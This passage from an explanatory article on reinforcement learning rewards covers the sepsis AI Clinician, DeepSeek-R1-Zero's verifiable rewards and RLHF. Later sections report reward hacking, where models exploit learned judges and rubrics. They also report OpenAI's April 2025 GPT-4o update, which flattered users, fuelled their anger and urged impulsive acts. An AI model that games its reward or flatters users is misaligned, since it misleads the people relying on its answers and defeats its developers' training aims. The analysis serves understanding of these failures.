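Knox and colleagues suggest using money as a common unit and basing the weights on what people would pay for each outcome. Governments already put a monetary value on small risks of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. A manoeuvre that added this much risk would need to save more than $11.60 in time, fuel and other costs. Pricing a passenger's fear when the car brakes late is harder, and stakeholders may disagree about whose costs should count. Designers could also train for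 several aims separately and choose the weights afterwards, so they could adjust to a change in fuel prices without retraining.

The rewards in the review came from research published between 2017 and 2020, so they are weak evidence about the cars that companies operate now. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving researchers paid too little attention to reward design. It adds that the right balance between aims depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

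### The sepsis "AI Clinician"

A driving program can train in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, but nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient with sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they don't know the best doses for each patient. An agent can't try random doses on people this ill, so the AI Clinician used offline reinforcement learning on records of doctors' past treatment decisions.

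*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions. The researchers split as much as 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, they assigned the patient to one of 750 states based on 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

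The program counted how often each treatment in each state led to each of the other states, and eventually to survival or death. It then worked backwards through these figures to find the treatment with the highest value in each state, among those that doctors had used reasonably often.

The agent received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if the patient died, with values ranging from −100 to 100. It received no reward for improving blood pressure during treatment. In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues emphasised the need to avoid low blood pressure. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that this matters, but replied that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between different blood pressure targets. Improving short-term readings can even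 reduce long-term survival, for example when doctors give too much fluid. Patients care about survival, but rewarding only survival makes the reward sparse.

The researchers tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

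### How records can mislead

Those results don't show that the AI Clinician would save lives, because doctors often don't record all their reasons for a treatment. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) identifies this as the core problem in learning from intensive care records, where the sickest patients get different treatment and the data only partly explain why.

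Suppose 200 patients have identical readings, but 100 of them look worse to their doctors, who give a drug only to those 100. Of these, 40 die, but 50 would have died without the drug. Of the 100 patients who don't get it, 20 die. The recorded death rate is 40% with the drug and 20% without, so an agent learning from these records would withhold a drug that saved ten lives. Patients who received the AI Clinician's recommended doses may likewise have survived more often because they were easier to treat.

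Evaluating the new policy creates a further difficulty. The records contain only the results of the doctors' policy, so researchers use a method called weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen:

estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Gᵢ is patient i's return. The weight wᵢ is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. If the new policy always picks one treatment and doctors pick it half the time, the weight doubles at each step where the patient received that treatment and falls to zero if they ever received a different one.

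The average patient in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 steps. If the doctors' treatment had a 50% chance of matching the policy's at each step, only one patient in 16,384 would match throughout, or about one in the whole set of 17,083 admissions. The same arithmetic applies to the cleaning robot's 20 junctions. Actual policies can overlap more than this, but the problem is still severe. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), to which the AI Clinician's developers contributed, gives the example of a sepsis policy tested on 3,855 patients, with an effective sample size of only a few dozen. It concludes that learning from records is more reliable for refining what doctors already do than for discovering new treatments.

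The few patients who count in the evaluation may also be unusual. Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the evaluation of this policy includes only patients who never received a drug, and they were the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician simply learned to do nothing, but the example also shows that this evaluation method can give a high score to a policy that would be dangerous for many patients.

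Komorowski and colleagues also simulated patients using their table of states. The simulation predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This close match shows that the table reproduces what happened under the doctors' treatment, but not what would happen under a different treatment.

Moving the system to a new setting also creates practical problems. When one study tried to apply the AI Clinician in emergency departments, fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, according to *Beyond Prediction* (2025).

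The choice of reward can change the result as much as the choice of treatment data. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* compares policies trained with seven different rewards. The policies' estimated death rates ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, against 14.5% for doctors. The reward that did worst alone was part of the combination that did best, so designers can't choose components just by testing each one separately.

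### When to start vasopressin

Newer studies have looked at narrower decisions. *TECM* (2025) trained policies for giving heparin, a blood thinner, to surgical patients with sepsis. It estimates that the best policy would cut the death rate from 1.83% to 0.74%. That is a very large effect for a change in how doctors use one existing drug, and the estimate again comes from records.

The best-known recent example is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), published in the medical journal *JAMA*. It studied patients with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Each hour, the agent decided only whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. It is much easier to find patients whose treatment matches the policy when there are two options than when there are 25.

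The reward was a weighted sum of death in hospital, blood pressure, a score for organ failure, the norepinephrine dose, and blood lactate, which doctors use to judge how severe the shock is. The agent learned from 3,608 patients in California, and the researchers then tested its rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
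| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, after adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The result held up in several checks, but it lost statistical significance when the researchers weighted all five parts of the reward equally or used two-hour steps. It also weakened when they lowered the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortens the agent's horizon from about 100 hours to 20. The finding therefore depends partly on choices that medical knowledge alone can't settle.

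An unrecorded factor could also account for the whole effect if it changed both the risk of death and the chance of following the rule by about 45%. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control.

*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, advises caution because the benefit is larger than earlier research would suggest. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a 5% lower risk of death, but the margin of error includes no benefit. These trials did not test the learned rule, however, and some subgroup results suggest that timing matters. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than doctors do.

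Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a September 2026 review, found that most AI models for intensive care were still in development or validation.

Doctors would also have to decide when to follow the advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* notes that a system meant to improve on standard care will sometimes recommend unusual doses, possibly without explaining why. Doctors have no agreed correct dose to check these against, so they have to judge whether an unusual dose is an improvement or a harmful mistake. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studies how critical care physicians respond to such advice. It scores their choices on a grid of treatments rated by experts, and separates the plan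 the AI mentioned from neighbouring plans and all others.

A randomised trial called VASSPR is now testing when to start vasopressin, but it does not test the learned rule. In the trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch in random order between adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The lower threshold is well below current guidelines, which suggest starting at about 0.25 to 0.5, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

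Random assignment should balance the unrecorded differences between patients that make hospital records hard to learn from. It is also a very restricted form of exploration, because the trial compares two strategies chosen by people, and doctors can depart from either for an individual patient. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support the learned rule's preference for starting early, but it would not show that the rule picks the right moment for each patient better than a fixed threshold does.

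## Language models trained on checkable answers: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The AI Clinician's reward depended on whether a patient was alive after 90 days, but a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem in a fraction of a second. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced R1-Zero, a language model that had become much better at mathematics and programming by being rewarded for answers that passed such checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint, gave the first account, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a revised one in Nature that September.

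R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had already learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, mainly Chinese and English. It therefore did not learn from scratch, although it had no worked solutions to copy during reinforcement learning. The "Zero" means only that DeepSeek skipped the usual step before reinforcement learning, in which a model imitates examples of good answers.

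The reward gave equal weight to correctness and format. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program compared it with the known answer. In programming, a compiler ran the model's code on a set of test cases. Researchers call correctness rewards like these verifiable rewards. The format reward required the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Guo and colleagues decided against using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

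### Comparing answers to the same question

AlphaZero and π∗0.6 both train a value function to help determine whether a result was better than expected. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does not use one. The model answers each question several times, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or 5. The model writes 16 solutions. Four give the right answer, 46, and most of the others give 52 because they count the multiples of 15 twice. Leaving the format aside, the four right answers get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage:

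A = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The size of these pushes depends on how many of the 16 were right:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
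|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all correct or all wrong. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so a solution with two errors that cancel out gets as much credit as a sound one.

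Two further terms keep each update small. For each answer, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If ε is 0.2, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one round brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates.

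For every update, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. In 10,400 updates, it produced about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. The model went through its set of questions 1.6 times, so people had to supply roughly 208,000 questions with known answers or tests.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% before this training to 77.9% after it. The preprint had reported a score of 71.0% after training, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). R1-Zero scored 86.7% when it answered each question many times and only its most common answer counted. These scores were remarkable in early 2025, but newer models have since scored higher.

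R1-Zero's solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. Its solutions were hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, since nothing in its reward discouraged this.

### At most one bit per attempt

A right-or-wrong reward carries very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one attempt's reward is at most

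H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is highest when success and failure are equally likely.

| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that all 16 answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.002% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

A model that succeeds 1% of the time would get 6.6 bits from being shown the right answer, as much as from 82 attempts marked right or wrong. A network with random weights, guessing the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000, gets 16.6 bits from seeing the correct token but an average of about 0.0002 bits from being told whether its guess was right. Pre-training shows the model the correct answer for every token of text, so it can teach a language in a way that a right-or-wrong reward could not. AlphaZero managed without pre-training partly because self-play kept its success rate close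 to 50%.

The choice of questions matters for the same reason. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that, for the same number of attempts, questions of medium difficulty produced the best average results in all three of its model settings. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the questions that most require new ways of reasoning are the ones the model never answers correctly, so they provide no reward to learn from. It argues that such training needs some outside structure before the reward becomes informative.

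On longer tasks, a model has to write more tokens for each bit of information it learns. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, on which OpenAI's o3 model succeeded half the time. Its guess is that each attempt takes about a million tokens of output. Even at the ideal success rate, the model would learn less than one bit per million tokens it writes.

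By this reasoning, reinforcement learning should be very slow. Yet language models often improve noticeably within ten updates, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The essay, which describes itself as speculative, attributes this to the kind of information the reward provides. Pre-training gives information about every token, but most of that information has little to do with solving the task, whereas the reward measures success directly. If only the number of bits mattered, a model should learn faster by imitating its own successful solutions token by token, but according to the essay, this works less well in practice than reinforcement learning.

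The formula also averages over successes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure about 0.01, so one success in a large batch can be very informative. The limit applies only to a single right-or-wrong reward. A shaped reward, such as credit for each software test passed, can carry more.

Reinforcement learning still needs a capable starting model. The essay accepts that it can make only changes that need few bits of information, and that it could not teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore often add "mid-training", a late stage of pre-training on text that resembles the later tasks, so that the model succeeds at least occasionally when reinforcement learning begins.

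### One attempt or a thousand

If the model must already succeed sometimes, training may only make it more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each question. Their measure, pass@k, is the proportion of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If a model's success rate on a question is p, its chance of answering correctly at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

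Suppose a base model (one that has had only pre-training) solves question A in 5% of attempts and question B in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per question, the base model has an average chance of 96% of solving a question at least once, and the trained model only 50%.

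Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared trained models with the base models they had started from, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the model's single-attempt success rate on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of questions it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

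On two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was more likely to write. Base models occasionally checked their own work, too, which makes R1-Zero's "wait" weaker evidence of a new skill. By contrast, a distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's written solutions, stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts each was given.

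With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a question as solved only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, training helped at every number of attempts.

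Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guesses almost never pass every test.

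Another possibility is that the training was too short. Researchers at NVIDIA used a method they called ProRL to train a small model for much longer than usual, and reported that it could solve problems its base model could not solve even with many attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared the released ProRL models with their base model, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. The second ProRL version solved 48 questions that the base model never did, but it failed on 175 that the base model solved.

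| Task | Attempts per question | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

ProRL kept its lead on three puzzle tasks at the largest number of attempts tested, so the NVIDIA researchers were right about some tasks. New solutions were rare in mathematics, where they made up 0.7% of the second version's successes, compared with 3.6% elsewhere. Most of the benefit came from reliably solving problems that had previously been solved only occasionally. That is a large practical gain, because users don't want to search through 2,048 attempts for one correct graph colouring.

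Part of this dispute comes from the definition of a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) requires the trained agent to solve at least one problem that the base agent cannot solve in any number of attempts. But as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible token some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. By that standard, training could hardly ever add an ability, even in the case of AlphaGo Zero, whose random first network could have played a perfect game by chance. It is more useful to compare how many attempts the base model needs and whether that many are practical.

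### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

Some models improve even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Training with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with uninformative rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

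The review gives three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% before the limit applies, while one at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Random rewards may therefore strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen often reasons by writing computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.
- **Memorised questions.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.
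- **A strong starting model.** A model that is usually right gives few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Researchers who favour this explanation say that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains in models other than Qwen.

Memorised questions can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The experiments used OLMo-2, whose developers have released copies saved at many points during pre-training. Even correct rewards barely helped the early copies. Later in pre-training, correct rewards worked but random ones had little effect. Once mid-training began, random rewards also produced large gains in some runs.

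Mao and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one saved at the end of pre-training and the other early in mid-training, on identical solutions with identical random rewards. When the first copy had written the solutions, its accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points and the second copy's by 4.5. The second copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the low average shows that most runs gained far less. Random rewards are therefore unreliable for training a model, but they are useful for finding out what it is ready to learn.

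A model's current score may not show this. Two OLMo copies started at 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but when trained with correct rewards, one reached at most 8.5% and the other 55%.

A model can also supply its own reward. One method rewards the most common answer in the group, and another rewards answers the model is confident in. The most common answer is often right. Choosing it raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, so training a model towards its own majority vote could make single answers more accurate. But in the earlier example the most common answer was 52, so the first method would reward the solutions that counted the multiples of 15 twice and penalise the four that were right.

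This kind of training uses no outside information about the right answer, so any improvement has to come from what the model already knows. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the less independent a reward is of the model, the more the results of training depend on the base model, the choice of tasks, and regularities in the evaluator that the model can exploit.

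The results with random rewards support Yue and colleagues' view that much of the improvement draws on pre-training. They also cast doubt on experiments that tested only Qwen models on old benchmarks, because almost any reward could look useful in that setting. Correct rewards can still add something, since even Qwen gained more from them and some OLMo copies improved substantially only with them.

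### Building new skills from old ones

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a commercial language model's method of reasoning is new, because they cannot search all of its training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small symbolic language and training a model on it from random weights. The model was first trained only on single steps, each replacing a symbol with a string of symbols or the reverse. It was then trained to reduce long strings to one symbol, with a reward of 1 for reaching the right symbol and 0 otherwise.

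The model could write only 256 tokens per attempt, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time, so it had to find shortcuts. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", it can replace "bae" with "a" in one move. Such shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered the original steps by about update 12,500. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

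The model improved faster at first when it was trained to imitate its own successful attempts, but then it stopped improving. Many of those attempts contained invalid shortcuts, which the model learned along with the valid steps. GRPO also lowers the probability of failed attempts, which discouraged invalid shortcuts because they were more common in those attempts.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures from familiar steps. The length limit makes these procedures seem newer than they are, though, because the base model might have solved more of the problems the long way with more tokens. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a small pre-trained language model, on problems about simplifying logic circuits. After training, the model could solve problems within 16 attempts that it had rarely solved in 1,024 attempts beforehand.

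Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on tasks that required them to combine simple skills. Some of the models could perform every skill separately but didn't improve under reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. After they were shown a modest number of combined solutions, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

Qu therefore argues that the answer depends on what the model can already do. If it occasionally solves a task, reinforcement learning mainly makes success more frequent. If it knows the steps but seldom combines them, reinforcement learning can teach it to, as long as it sometimes succeeds. If it lacks one of the steps, it usually needs more examples first. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on basic skills transferred only weakly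 to tasks that also required an unfamiliar one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* provides some evidence for the other side. It identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were not noticeably active early in reinforcement learning but were by the end.

A model can produce new results just by becoming more reliable. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Like the cleaning robot at its 20 junctions, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the proof 36% of the time, without learning any new kind of step. Tests on short problems could miss this effect, because the base model can already solve those within a few hundred attempts.

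In 2026, AI systems solved many mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They produced mathematics that no person had written down, which is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat human solutions. The results are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model, because better pre-training or a very large number of attempts could have led to the same proofs. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems and as many attempts, as Yue and colleagues did with easier questions.

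### Tasks with no answer key

Mathematics is unusually well suited to verifiable rewards because a program can check even a formal proof of something nobody has proved before. No program can check in the same way whether an essay is persuasive or a research question is worth asking. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

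That evidence comes from the first results of a project they plan to repeat with newer models, and it doesn't show that verifiable rewards caused the gap. Part of the gap may come from how capabilities are measured. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and a program can grade. Such tasks are also the easiest to turn into rewards, so a model's benchmark scores may rise faster than its usefulness in other work.

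DeepSeek's results show that training on checkable answers can have a narrow effect. After R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues trained a more general model, R1, in several stages. The table compares R1's AIME scores with its scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after imitating a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
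| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After imitating a wider range of examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, after reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning added 15 points on AIME, but it raised the AlpacaEval score only a little and slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score. Those last two scores, which measure helpfulness, rose sharply only in the final stage, when DeepSeek added rewards from models that rated responses for helpfulness and safety.

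To train the helpfulness judge, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, because a model may favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and made sure the preferred answers were not generally longer, so that the judge would not learn to reward length. V3 made these comparisons using a prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so some of R1's gain on that test may come from learning what scores well under this style of grading.

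A rubric makes a judge's task more specific. For a leaflet about a medicine, people might give 4 points for stating the maximum dose, 3 for plain language and 3 for listing the side effects that require a doctor. A model then checks each item, and the reward is the total, a weighted sum like those for driving. A leaflet that recommends the medicine to the wrong patients could therefore still score 10 out of 10 if the rubric has no item about who should take it.

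*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that both hand-written rewards and rewards from models are vulnerable to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues encountered this problem with R1. They used the helpfulness and safety judges for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training with the preference reward could lead the model to exploit it. OpenAI used ratings from users for a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Such ratings bring human judgement back into the reward, but people can also rate bad answers highly.

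## A reward taken from users: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Training a chatbot takes millions of rewards, far more than people could supply one at a time. Developers therefore collect a smaller number of human judgements and train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can score any answer, including one that nobody has read. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

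### Turning comparisons into a score

People usually see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe as standard:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

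Suppose someone with no savings asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles. Answer A warns about the money, and answer B calls the plan inspired. If 75 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting score for A is 1.1 higher than the score for B, because 1/(1 + e^−1.1) is 0.75. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1.1 and 0 fit as well as 5.1 and 4. If 60 of the 100 had preferred B, B would score 0.4 more than A.

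An algorithm such as GRPO then trains the chatbot on these scores, making the higher-scoring answers to each request more likely. This step doesn't check whether an answer deserves its high score. If most people preferred to hear that the candle plan was inspired, the chatbot learns to praise such plans.

### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

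OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. As with the driving rewards, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

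An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' signal has 10% of the weight, the candid answer gets the higher combined reward, 0.77 to 0.63. If it has 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the chatbot towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

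Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause of the model's sycophancy. News coverage such as DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* focused on them, but OpenAI was less certain. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI thought each might have contributed once they were combined.

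Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares the results with those of the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users. It later called this the wrong decision.

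The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences between answers, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on the test. Only the expert testers were in a position to notice that users were happy with worse answers.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality. In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI said it would also test for sycophancy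 before each launch, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results were good.

### A reward for goblins

A later mistake at OpenAI was easier to trace because researchers could count how often a particular word appeared. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could choose. The reward was meant to encourage playful language. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, the reward favoured those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

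Answers given under the Nerdy instructions made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. During training, mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit.

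OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress mentions of the creatures. Stray mentions of goblins do little harm, but a habit of agreeing with people could spread in the same way and would be much harder to count.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

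Both cases are examples of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) emphasises that reward hacking can damage the real aim. The problem follows from Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so the team used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

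The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The true score then followed this curve:

true score = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

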